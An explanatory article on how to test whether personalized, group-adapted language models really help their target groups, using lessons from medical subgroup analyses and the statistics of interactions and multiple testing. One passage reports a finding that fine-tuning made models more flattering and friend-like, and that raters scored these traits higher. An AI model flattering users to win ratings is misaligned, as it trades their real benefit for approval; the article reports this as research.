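# Testing whether personalized alignment helps the groups it targets

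## What personalized alignment is and what it would mean for it to help a group

Personalized alignment means training or prompting a language model so that its behavior fits a particular user or group. The method is called group-adaptive when it targets a group, such as people who share an age band, a religion or a political leaning. Such systems are already in use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT with its own safeguards and study features. The company automatically moves users to this version if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot for students in Estonia that builds in the local curriculum. There the company lets localization change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

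Whether the people in such a group are better off with their own version of a model is an empirical question. It is harder than it looks, and answering it requires some knowledge of how models learn preferences.

### Preference fine-tuning

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then scraps of web pages. Engineers turn such a model into an assistant in three steps. First, they train it to follow instructions. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and train a reward model, a second network that predicts those choices by scoring each response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get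 higher scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model.

The standard reward model assumes that the chance of someone preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the two scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula stands for the person choosing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, worked out what follows when people disagree. The fitted probability equals the share of raters who chose response 1, so training amounts to a majority vote, and the smaller of two disagreeing groups always ends up further from the fitted value than the larger one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than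 Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of annotators who want direct answers and 40% who want careful caveats. If each camp were unanimous, the fitted probability of preferring the direct answer would be 0.6. That misses the majority by 0.4 and the minority by 0.6, and the finished model would lean toward directness with everybody.

### Ways of adapting a model

Personalizing a model takes the fewest resources when developers describe the user or group in the prompt and leave the model's weights, the numbers set in training, unchanged. The description can be one line naming a demographic category or a longer summary of what the person has said they like. Many systems instead search the user's past activity and add the records that seem relevant to the request to the prompt.

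A developer can also train separate weights for each group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 American demographic groups, including Democrats, people on low incomes and people who have never married. For each group, it trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to an otherwise unchanged model), using the group's most common answers to Pew survey questions as the preferred responses. *CuMA* (2026) uses a mixture of adapters chosen partly by the user's demographics. Its rationale is that a single set of weights trained on conflicting cultures will settle on an average ("mean collapse").

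Unlike both of these approaches, learning a code for each user doesn't require anyone to name the groups beforehand. Li and colleagues give every user a code, which is a short list of numbers. They adjust these numbers together with the model until they capture what the user's choices have in common, then feed them in ahead of the prompt. A new user gets a generic code. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, apply a similar idea to the reward model. They model each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and estimate the weights from ten of the user's responses. In their human evaluation, the personalized responses won 67% of comparisons with default GPT-4o responses.

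### Why adapt to groups

Default models fit some people better than others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked 23 open-weight models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the spread of each model's ratings with that of real annotators on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. With no demographic information in the prompt, every model came closest to college-educated annotators. Most also fit White annotators better than Black ones, by an average of 0.089 for models without instruction tuning and 0.047 for models with it.

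Averaging ratings into one score per model also hides disagreement between groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in live conversation. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes ranking models so that no sufficiently large group of users prefers a lower-ranked model to every model near the top.

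This is good evidence that people differ. It is not yet evidence that adapting a model to them helps.

### The group-by-model table

Suppose members of three age groups rate four models. The generic model is the base model, not adapted to any user or group. The pooled model was fine-tuned on everyone's preference data together, with no information about who provided which data. The other two received the same amount of training as the pooled model, one for the group doing the rating and the other for a different group. The ratings below, out of 100, are invented.

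| Group | Generic | Pooled | Adapted to this group | Adapted to another group | Group gain | Targeting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 | +6 | 0 |
| 35–54 | 57 | 64 | 64 | 64 | +7 | 0 |
| 55+ | 52 | 60 | 60 | 60 | +8 | 0 |

The group gain is the adapted model's score minus the generic model's score among members of one group. The smallest group gain, 6 in the table, is called the benefit of personalization. The targeting gain is the part of the group gain that remains when the comparison model has had the same amount of training, but not aimed at that group.

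A developer who tested only the generic and adapted models would correctly report that every group gained and that the worst-served group gained most. But all of the improvement came from additional preference training, so the developer could have shipped one model for every group. That training might, for instance, have made answers longer in a way that nearly everyone likes.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people who had rated models two years earlier for the PRISM dataset and had them rate several models without knowing which was which. The model fine-tuned to each individual scored 5.78 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale. The pooled model scored 4.33 points above the generic one, so roughly three quarters of the gain did not require personalization.

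Equal training means training the pooled model and each group's model on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Otherwise, a pooled model trained on all the data would see more examples than any group's model, and if it performed better, the reason might just be that the group's model had too little data. A developer deciding what to deploy may reasonably want to see results for the full pooled model as well.

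Comparing a group's own model with one adapted to another group, instead of with the pooled model, can exaggerate the case for targeting, though it is easier because the group models already exist. If the column for the model adapted to another group read 58, 57 and 51, each group would rate its own model 7 to 9 points above the other group's model but still gain nothing over pooled training.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for single users. Their model uses a user's past articles to help sort news articles into 15 categories, and it was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history. That was 2.3 percentage points better than a model trained without histories, 4.8 points better than their own model with the history removed only at test time, and 10.1 points better than that model given a random stranger's history.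 The last two gaps are larger because a model that has learned to rely on a history does badly when it gets the wrong one or none. Much of the 10.1-point gap also came from topic, since the category labels of the past articles alone reproduced 86% of it.

Romanova and colleagues then tested the model on held-out users, whose data had not been used in training. The advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's history was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for new users. The 95% confidence interval for new users was −1.1 to 2.2. Such an interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Because this one includes zero, the data are compatible with a small benefit, no benefit or a small loss.

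A targeting gain on its own is not enough either. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) chooses which of a user's records to put in the prompt partly by how much more they help than matched records from other people. It counts that advantage only where the user's records, taken together, beat an empty profile. Otherwise, harmful records could score well because the other people's records did even more harm. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports a roughly similar case, in which the match between profile and user made some difference but the response written without the profile still won more often. Without seeing the user's profile, an evaluator preferred that response in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the true profile cut this to 54.8%, and scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift.

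### Three claims

People who argue for personalization often conflate three claims: that groups differ in preference, that the adapted model beats the generic one within a group, and that the targeting caused the gain. The rank shifts in Petrova and colleagues' data support only the first claim, because nobody adapted a model. The 67% win rate in Shenfeld and colleagues' evaluation supports the second. Only a comparison with equal, untargeted training can support the third.

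Gârbacea concludes from evidence of annotator disagreement that personalization "offers a genuine Pareto improvement", a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The supporting figures are average gains of 15–30% over non-personalized baselines. Some people could still be worse off despite an average gain, and the figures don't establish what caused the gains.

Occhipinti and colleagues found both gaps in one dataset. Naming the annotator's group in the prompt barely changed the fit of instruction-tuned models on average, but fit improved for White annotators and for men while it fell by 0.033 for Black annotators, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The prompts tended to help on politeness, for a reason that had little to do with groups. The models had rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), and naming a group tended to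 raise the ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction that group differed from the average. These results show the same pattern as the invented table, although the models here were standing in for raters and were not serving users.

Targeting can have a real effect. On survey questions where groups disagree, Zhao and colleagues' DPO-trained adapters picked their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time. Other groups' adapters picked that answer 28.0% of the time, and the unadapted model picked it 29.1% of the time. A general improvement would have raised scores for the other groups' adapters too. A one-line description of the group in the prompt had a much smaller effect, 30.2% against 28.2%.

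A model can match a group's survey answers or earn high ratings from its members without leaving them better off. For example, when a student asks for a quick answer, ChatGPT for Teens can guide them through the steps instead. A teenager might well rate that response lower but learn more from it. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and that people gave higher ratings for both traits. The table works with any score, but it shows gains only in the score chosen.

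### When differences between groups pay

Even a real, well-measured difference in effects between groups may not be a reason to personalize. The next example, also with invented ratings, has two response styles and two groups of equal size.

| | Younger, style A | Younger, style B | Older, style A | Older, style B | Best single style, average | Each group's best, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
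| Case 1 | 70 | 62 | 66 | 64 | 68 (A) | 68 |
| Case 2 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 66 | 66 (A) | 68 |

In case 1, the advantage of style A is four times as large among the young as among the old, and a big enough study would detect this difference. Style A is still better for both groups, so everyone should get it. In case 2, the best style differs between the groups, and adapting adds 2 points. Personalization can help only if effects vary between groups, since otherwise the same style would be best for every group, but case 1 shows that varying effects are not sufficient.

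Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, compare two hypothetical marketing experiments in which the effect of one text message over another varies equally with income. Choosing each person's message by income adds 0.4 to the better message's average result when the two messages' averages are close (24.5 and 26.5), but nothing when they are far apart (19.5 and 31.5). In two large field experiments on flu vaccination, they found that picking a message for each person improved on the best single message by 18% in one and 4% in the other. Gains shrink when the people who respond well to one message also respond well to the others, which seems likely for chatbot answers too, since clarity and accuracy suit almost everyone.

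By this standard, most of the rank shifts that Petrova and colleagues report may not matter, because shifts in the middle of the ranking don't change anyone's best choice. But some shifts do change the top model, with young Americans ranking Magistral Medium first and the older groups ranking Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) estimates the average outcome under the best rule for assigning treatments by personal characteristics, and subtracts the average outcome when everyone gets the single best treatment. In theory the difference cannot be negative, because the rule could assign everyone the same treatment, but in practice it can be, because finding the best treatment for each subgroup takes more data than finding the best one overall. One of the paper's cases is a randomized trial in which chance decided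 whether patients with depression got a drug, psychotherapy or both, so the groups otherwise differed only by luck. Li and Brunskill found no significant benefit from personalizing the choice. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true effect, was above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

### How this differs from medicine

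Most subgroup claims in medicine are simpler than claims about a personalized policy. Everyone in the treatment arm of a drug trial takes the same drug, and the analyst tests whether it works better in, say, women than in men. Statisticians call such a difference in effect an interaction.

In group-adaptive alignment, each group's treatment is a different model. If older users gain 8 points and younger users gain 6, older users may be easier to help, or their model may have had cleaner training data. Comparing the two gains can't distinguish these explanations, but having every group rate every model can. When groups rate the generic and pooled models, they all receive the same treatment, as in a drug trial. When they also rate the models adapted to other groups, researchers can measure the interaction between group and model. With two groups and two adapted models, this interaction is the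 first group's rating of its own model minus its rating of the other group's model, plus the same difference for the second group. Medicine's tests for interactions can therefore be applied to alignment only in studies where people also rate the models adapted to other groups.

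## What happened to subgroup claims in medical trials

Medical researchers have spent decades testing whether treatments work better in some groups of patients than in others. They have reported many such differences, usually on weak evidence, and some of those reports determined who got a drug.

### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning about subgroup claims comes from a successful trial, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2), which enrolled 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals. The trial randomized who got daily aspirin for a month and who got a placebo and, separately, who got streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* that 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%) died of vascular causes within five weeks,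 compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo (11.8%; p < 0.00001).

The group then split the patients by astrological sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin looked useless or slightly harmful. Among everyone else it looked excellent, with 654 deaths on aspirin against 869 on placebo. Peto, who helped set up the trial, explained in *Current misconception 3* (2011) that he and the other investigators had calculated the effect of aspirin for each of the 12 signs and then combined the least promising ones. At the other extreme, aspirin seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns.

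The joke mocked a request for more respectable subgroups. According to SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart*, which recounts a BBC radio interview with Peto, *The Lancet* asked for the results broken down by type of patient before it published the trial. Peto objected to this kind of data dredging but eventually agreed, and he put the star signs first.

In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin had no apparent effect on deaths among people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack. These differences in aspirin's effect were about as large as the one the trial found between astrological signs. A doctor who saw only the medical subgroups could easily have believed them and withheld aspirin. But among patients with a previous heart attack, aspirin clearly prevented further ones (38 of 1,454 had another in hospital, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo), and it would be odd for a drug to do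 that without saving lives. The ISIS-2 group recommended giving the overall result more weight than a subgroup's own data when there is little evidence that effects really vary.

The star sign whose patients appear to benefit can also change with the outcome measured. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the EBCTCG, an international group that pools breast cancer trials, covers the earlier ISIS-1 trial of atenolol, another heart drug. Leo was the only sign with a significant benefit when researchers counted deaths up to the day after treatment began, but Scorpio was the only one when they counted deaths over the first week.

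### Claims that affected treatment

In 1978, a trial of 585 people who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, appeared to show that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. Only 179 participants were women, too few to establish that aspirin didn't help them. Even so, according to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspirin for this purpose only in men and did not include women until 1998.

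Other subgroup claims remain unresolved. MERIT-HF tested the drug metoprolol in 3,991 people with chronic heart failure, and the investigators stopped it early because the drug was saving lives. Patients in the United States did not seem to share this benefit. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) reports hazard ratios, which compare death rates on the drug and on placebo, of 1.05 for American patients and 0.55 for everyone else, where 1 means no difference. An interaction test gave a p-value of 0.003, far stronger evidence than most subgroup claims have, but the FDA ran that test only after seeing the results. It is hard to think why a heart drug would fail only in American patients. The US label includes the finding, with a note that nobody knows whether it was real or due to chance.

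Regulators can also draw different conclusions from the same subgroup results. The CAPRIE trial compared clopidogrel with aspirin in people at risk of heart attacks and strokes, and found 8.7% fewer such events with clopidogrel. The reduction was 23.8% in people with diseased leg arteries and 7.3% in those with a previous stroke, while those with a previous heart attack did slightly worse on clopidogrel. The authority for England and Wales concluded that all these patients benefited, but its German counterpart accepted a benefit only for the people with diseased arteries. The interaction test had a p-value of 0.042, which was not strong enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

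### Differences that held up

Some subgroup effects are real. Before the ISIS-2 trial, doctors had good reason to expect streptokinase to work better the sooner a patient got it, because heart muscle dies while a clot blocks its blood supply. The investigators therefore chose time since the onset of pain as their most important secondary analysis before seeing any results. Streptokinase cut the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered the trial within 4 hours and by 17% in those who entered between 5 and 24 hours. When the investigators pooled six trials, the reduction was 31% within 3 hours and 14% after 6 hours.

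This was a true interaction, but late patients still did better with the drug than without it, so the right response was to treat people faster while still treating those who arrived late. GISSI, an earlier Italian trial, had found no significant benefit among patients who arrived after more than 6 hours, and anyone who relied on that result would have denied them a useful drug. The ISIS-2 group estimated that treating late arrivals as well could double the number of people who benefited.

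In lung cancer, a subgroup difference led to much narrower use of drugs such as gefitinib, which block EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some tumors. *Statistical Methods for Establishing Personalized Treatment Rules in Oncology* describes a trial in which a preplanned analysis found that gefitinib prolonged survival among non-smokers but not among smokers. Smoking history turned out to be a rough guide to whether a tumor carried EGFR mutations. *Seeing the Trees From the Forest* recounts that the evidence first favored giving EGFR drugs to everyone with advanced disease, then to people who had smoked little or never, and finally only to those whose tumors had the mutations. For these patients, the drugs went from third-choice treatment to first.

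### BiDil

The FDA's approval of BiDil in 2005 raised the same problem with a racial label, and nobody has yet found a better marker than race. BiDil is a pill that combines two older drugs, hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate. The FDA approved it for heart failure in patients who identify as Black, and it was the first drug the agency had approved for a single racial group.

The claim that BiDil helps Black patients with heart failure began with a subgroup analysis. The FDA had rejected the drug in 1997, when the evidence came from two older trials that had enrolled men of different races. Researchers then split those trials by race and saw an apparent survival benefit among Black men but little among white men. To follow this up, researchers enrolled 1,050 self-identified Black patients in the African-American Heart Failure Trial and added either BiDil or a placebo to their usual treatment.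 Taylor and colleagues reported in 2004 that the trial was stopped early because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of the BiDil group.

Defenders of the approval, including FDA officials, argued that the agency had good evidence that the drug greatly helped the people it was approved for, and that the older trials showed little sign of a benefit in white patients. Heart failure was killing Black Americans at high rates, they said, and more would have died while researchers looked for the biological reason for the difference. The Association of Black Cardiologists had co-sponsored the trial.

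Critics mostly accepted that BiDil worked but objected to the label. Race is a social category that goes along with ancestry, diet, blood pressure, income and access to care, any of which might explain the result. Some white patients probably also share whatever makes the drug effective. The legal scholar Jonathan Kahn pointed to a commercial motive, since the original patent expired in 2007 but the patent on using the drug in Black patients ran until 2020. Critics also worried that the approval would encourage people to think of races as biologically distinct.

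In a panel discussion published as *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* (Roes and Wittes, 2023), the physician David Kent said that a variable like sex or age may only be a proxy for an unmeasured cause, even when its interaction with treatment is significant. But he also said that doctors don't generally need to know the cause to target a treatment well.

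The trial is a good reason to give BiDil to Black patients with heart failure. Because it enrolled only Black participants, it cannot show whether the drug works better in them than in other people, so it does not justify withholding the drug from anyone else. The only evidence for such a difference is still the older subgroup analysis. Similarly, a study that tests an adapted language model only on its target group cannot show whether the adaptation helps that group more than others.

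### How often the claims have good support

Individual cases could be unrepresentative, so several teams have checked many claims at once. In *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012) looked at trials from 2007 in major clinical journals. Of the 207 trials that reported subgroup analyses, 64 included a claim of a subgroup effect on the main outcome. Trained reviewers independently compared each claim with ten criteria, such as whether the researchers had planned the analysis and whether other studies had found the same effect.

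Of the 64 claims, 54 (84%) met four or fewer criteria. Only six were supported by a statistically significant interaction test, and only four matched the researchers' prediction of which group would benefit more. Confident wording did not indicate quality, as only three of the 20 claims that the reviewers classed as strong met more than five criteria.

A claim that meets few criteria may still be true, and a careful team might have reported its methods badly. Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski (2017), in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, came closer to testing whether claims were true. They took claims from the abstracts of randomized trials, checked whether each trial's own data supported them, and looked for later attempts to confirm them. Of the 117 claims, 46 had a significant interaction test. Other researchers had tried to corroborate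 only five of those 46, and none of the attempts produced a significant interaction.

Zero out of five is discouraging, but five is a small sample, and the later trials may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The 41 supported claims that nobody retested may matter more, because a doctor reading one of those abstracts could not have known whether the difference would show up again.

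Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 phase 3 trials from 2004 to 2020, with 331,653 participants. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that typically come before approval. Only 55 of them claimed that a treatment worked differently in different groups, and those 55 made 101 such claims. The reviewers rated the credibility of each claim with ICEMAN, a 2020 instrument for judging subgroup effects. They rated 25 claims as very low, 69 as low, 7 as moderate and none as high.

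More than half of the trials that claimed a subgroup difference (29 of 55) reported no interaction test. A typical trial tested nine subgroup effects, but only one of the 379 trials corrected for the number of tests. Trials that missed their main goal ran about two more subgroup tests on average than trials that met it. Their odds of claiming a difference without an interaction test were also about 4.5 times as high, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 15.6.

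### Rescuing a failed trial

Researchers look for subgroups after a disappointing result because they may have spent years on the treatment, and the data nearly always contain some type of patient who seems to have done well on it. Peto told CancerNetwork that subgroup analysis resembles "a machine for producing false-negative results" when the treatment works, and will probably produce false positives when it doesn't.

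*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) reviews five stroke treatments. The first trial of each found no significant effect overall but a promising subgroup, so researchers ran a second trial in that type of patient. The table gives odds ratios for a poor outcome, with 95% confidence intervals, where the review reports them. A ratio below 1 favors the treatment.

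| Treatment | Promising subgroup | Result in the subgroup | Result of the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piracetam | Treated within 7 hours | Better score, not significant (p = 0.07) | Stopped early, never published |
| Clomethiazole | Severe strokes | 0.62 (0.43–0.88) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | Bleeding near the surface | 0.69 (0.47–1.01) | 0.86 (0.62–1.20) |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within 6 hours | 0.51 (0.32–0.80) | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
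| Nerinetide | No clot-dissolving drug | Poor outcome in 40.7%, against 50.2% on placebo | Poor outcome in 54.6%, against 54.3% on placebo |

None of the second trials showed a benefit, and the estimates for clomethiazole and glyceryl trinitrate leaned toward harm.

Some of these claims were weak from the start. The piracetam researchers had planned to compare patients treated before and after 6 hours, found nothing, and then saw a possible benefit when they moved the cutoff to 7 hours. The clomethiazole team had planned to use a scale of stroke severity, but it chose patients for the second trial using a different definition, which it had applied only after seeing the data.

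Glyceryl trinitrate is a more worrying case because its supporters did so much right. They had defined the subgroup beforehand, and the interaction was significant. Animal studies, a small ambulance trial and a pooled analysis of five trials all supported the finding. But the first trial had tested 15 subgroups, and the promising one contained only 271 of the trial's 4,011 patients.

If a treatment has no effect on average but helps one group, it has to harm others, which supporters of subgroup claims tend to overlook. Janet Wittes, a statistician on the panel with Kent, described an early trial of the antibody oregovomab for ovarian cancer. Among high-risk patients, 79% of those on the drug were alive and free of disease after six months, compared with 39% on placebo. Among lower-risk patients, those on the drug did worse, and the evidence of harm was as strong as the evidence of benefit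 in the high-risk group. The investigators accepted only the evidence of benefit and ran a phase 3 trial in high-risk patients, which found no difference. The same arithmetic applies to an adapted model that has no average gain but appears to help one group of users.

Bath and colleagues chose their examples and did not search systematically, so their five failures out of five can't show how often subgroup claims fail. They knew of no successful follow-up to a single neutral stroke trial. One of the five claims, about surgery for surface bleeding, may have been right. The second surgery trial had only 601 patients, fewer than the first, and when the reviewers combined patients with surface bleeding from both trials, the odds ratio was 0.78, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.00. Pooled data from three trials of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase suggested that it still worked between 3 and 4.5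 hours after a stroke, and a new trial confirmed this.

### Why averages can mislead

Distrust of subgroup claims can go too far. A trial estimates an average effect, but a doctor has to decide how to treat one patient. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* argues that this mismatch caused much of the early hostility to evidence-based medicine, and that the critics were partly right. It recommends studying how effects vary and warns against relying on expert opinion instead.

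The best evidence for this view is arithmetic about risk. Kent noted that the same trial can include patients with a 1% risk of a bad outcome and others with a 10% risk. Suppose a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter and has a serious side effect in 5 of every 1,000 people. It prevents 25 bad outcomes per 1,000 high-risk patients but only 2.5 per 1,000 low-risk patients. If the side effect is as bad as the outcome, high-risk patients should take the drug and low-risk patients should not. An interaction test on the proportional effect would not detect this difference, because the drug cuts risk by a quarter in both groups.

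Peto recommends applying the overall proportional effect to each patient's baseline risk, which usually guides treatment better than the results within a subgroup. The PATH statement, guidance on predicting how treatment effects vary, also gives baseline risk a central role.

Averages can also hide the benefit of a targeted drug. If a drug halves deaths in the one fifth of patients whose tumors have its target and does nothing for the rest, overall deaths fall by only 10%, assuming both groups start with the same risk. A trial designed to detect a bigger effect would probably miss this, and the company might abandon a drug that worked. *Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* argues this with simulations that compare the survival times of 334 real lung cancer patients with those of an invented treated group of the same size. The article describes these simulations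 as limited. They show that a trial can go wrong this way, but not how often real trials do. The history of EGFR drugs is better evidence because the subgroup existed and the guidelines changed to match it.

In *Treating Individuals 2*, Rothwell (2005) proposes that researchers who expect an important subgroup effect either make the trial large enough to detect it or pool several trials. The article opens with a remark by the physician Alvan Feinstein that statisticians rightly condemn subgroups dredged from the data and clinicians rightly value those that follow from an understanding of the disease.

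A plausible explanation for a subgroup difference is less reliable than it sounds. Bath and colleagues mention a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which men seemed to benefit more than women, perhaps because women's smaller arteries made the operation riskier. If women had benefited more, someone could have explained that men's arteries were more diseased. Even good explanations proposed before the data are collected often fail. Lisa McShane, a cancer biostatistician on the same panel as Kent, said that matching drugs to tumor mutations had produced some amazing successes, but guessed that about 20% or fewer of the early trials testing such matches had succeeded.

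## How many tests, small groups and flexible analysis produce false subgroup effects

Simple arithmetic predicts many of the failed subgroup claims in medicine, and it applies equally to ratings of adapted models.

### The chance of at least one false positive

When there is no true effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If an analyst runs k independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

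1 − (1 − a)^k

where a is the significance level, here 0.05.

If no subgroup effects exist, three independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive. Song and Bachmann (2016), in *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine*, got the same figure from simulated trials in which three patient characteristics had no influence on the treatment's effect. For the 15 subgroups in the stroke trial of glyceryl trinitrate, Bath and colleagues put the chance at about 54%.

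Suppose an evaluator adapts models to 13 groups, the number Zhao and colleagues used, and scores each on seven outcomes, for a total of 91 tests. If adaptation had no effect, we would still expect about 4.6 significant results (91 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one would be 99%. About half of these false positives would look like gains, so an evaluator who reported only gains would typically have about two to report.

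The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but these would be correlated. The same person can be a Democrat, have a low income and never have married, and people who find an answer helpful also tend to find it clear. Correlation leaves the expected number of false positives at 4.6 but makes them more likely to occur together. In the extreme case where the seven outcomes always agree, the evaluator is effectively running 13 tests, and if the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false positive falls to 49%. But each false positive then appears on all seven outcomes, which makes it look convincing.

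### Significant in one group but not in another

Analysts often test each group separately, find a significant effect in one but not in another, and mistakenly conclude that the groups differ. Andrew Gelman illustrates this with two experiments in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In a version of his example about users, an adapted model gains 25 points among older people and 10 points among younger people, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the gain for older people is significant (p = 0.012) and the gain for younger people is not. The difference between the gains is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, because both estimates contribute chance error. The difference is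 therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence that the groups differ.

Much bigger gaps in p-values can mislead in the same way. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that estimates with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 are only 1.53 standard errors apart, although the first looks like strong evidence and the second like none. If the estimates come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times that of each estimate, so the difference is again about 1.1 of its own standard errors from zero.

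Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, did run the interaction test. Their trial of a sealing patch in 315 patients after pancreatic surgery had found no significant reduction in leaks overall (16.3% with the patch against 23.2% without it; p = 0.12). Among patients whose surgeons had sewn the pancreas closed by hand, 10.0% had leaks with the patch and 26.2% without it (p = 0.014). Among those whose surgeons had used staples, the rate was 21.1% in both groups. The interaction test gave p = 0.034.

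To correct for multiple testing, the team divided the 0.05 threshold by two, because two subgroups had looked promising. But it had examined more than a dozen characteristics, and it acknowledged choosing the number two after seeing the results. Even with this correction, the p-value of 0.034 missed the new threshold of 0.025. Only the separate tests within subgroups passed.

### What it costs to test a difference

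Suppose N people take part in a study. Half of them rate the adapted model and half rate the comparison model, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ. An average of n ratings has a variance, which is the square of its standard error, of σ²/n. The overall effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 ratings each, so its variance is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If the participants also fall into two equal groups, the interaction is one group's effect minus the other's. It involves four averages of N/4 ratings each, and its variance is

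4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the overall effect. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of people, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes four times the sample. Detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times the sample, because the standard error must be halved again.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, treats an interaction half the size of the average effect as a reasonable default. For example, if the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. Some readers objected that interactions need not be this small, and Gelman agrees that the ratio depends on the case. If the effects are 40 and 0, the average is still 20 but the interaction is 40, and detecting it takes no more people than detecting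 the average effect.

Large reversals, which give the best reason to personalize, are also the easiest differences to detect. In the first invented table, the youngest users gained 6 points and the oldest gained 8. In a study of those two groups alone, the average gain would be 7 and the interaction 2, so detecting the interaction would take 49 times the sample needed to detect the average gain. In the later example, where younger people preferred style A by 8 points and older people preferred style B by 4, the average effect of A is only 2 and the interaction is 12. Detecting that interaction takes one ninth of the sample needed to detect the average effect.

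Most groups of interest are smaller than half the population. If a group makes up a share p of the sample, and half its members rate each model, its own effect has a variance of 4σ²/(pN). The effect among everyone else has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − p)N). Adding them gives

(4σ²/N) × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(p(1 − p))

so the interaction needs 1/(p(1 − p)) times the sample for the same precision. That is 4 when p is one half, and it grows quickly as the group shrinks.

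Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the true average gain is 5 points. A study with 784 raters then has an 80% chance of finding a significant result, which is called 80% power. The table shows how many raters a study would need for the same power to detect an interaction.

| Group's share of the sample | Factor 1/(p(1 − p)) | Raters for an interaction of 5 points | Raters for an interaction of 2.5 points |
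|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 8,711 | 34,844 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 16,505 | 66,021 |

Recruiting equal numbers of people from the small group and from the rest brings the factor back down to 4. Having each person rate both models usually reduces the noise, which lowers all of these numbers but doesn't change the factor.

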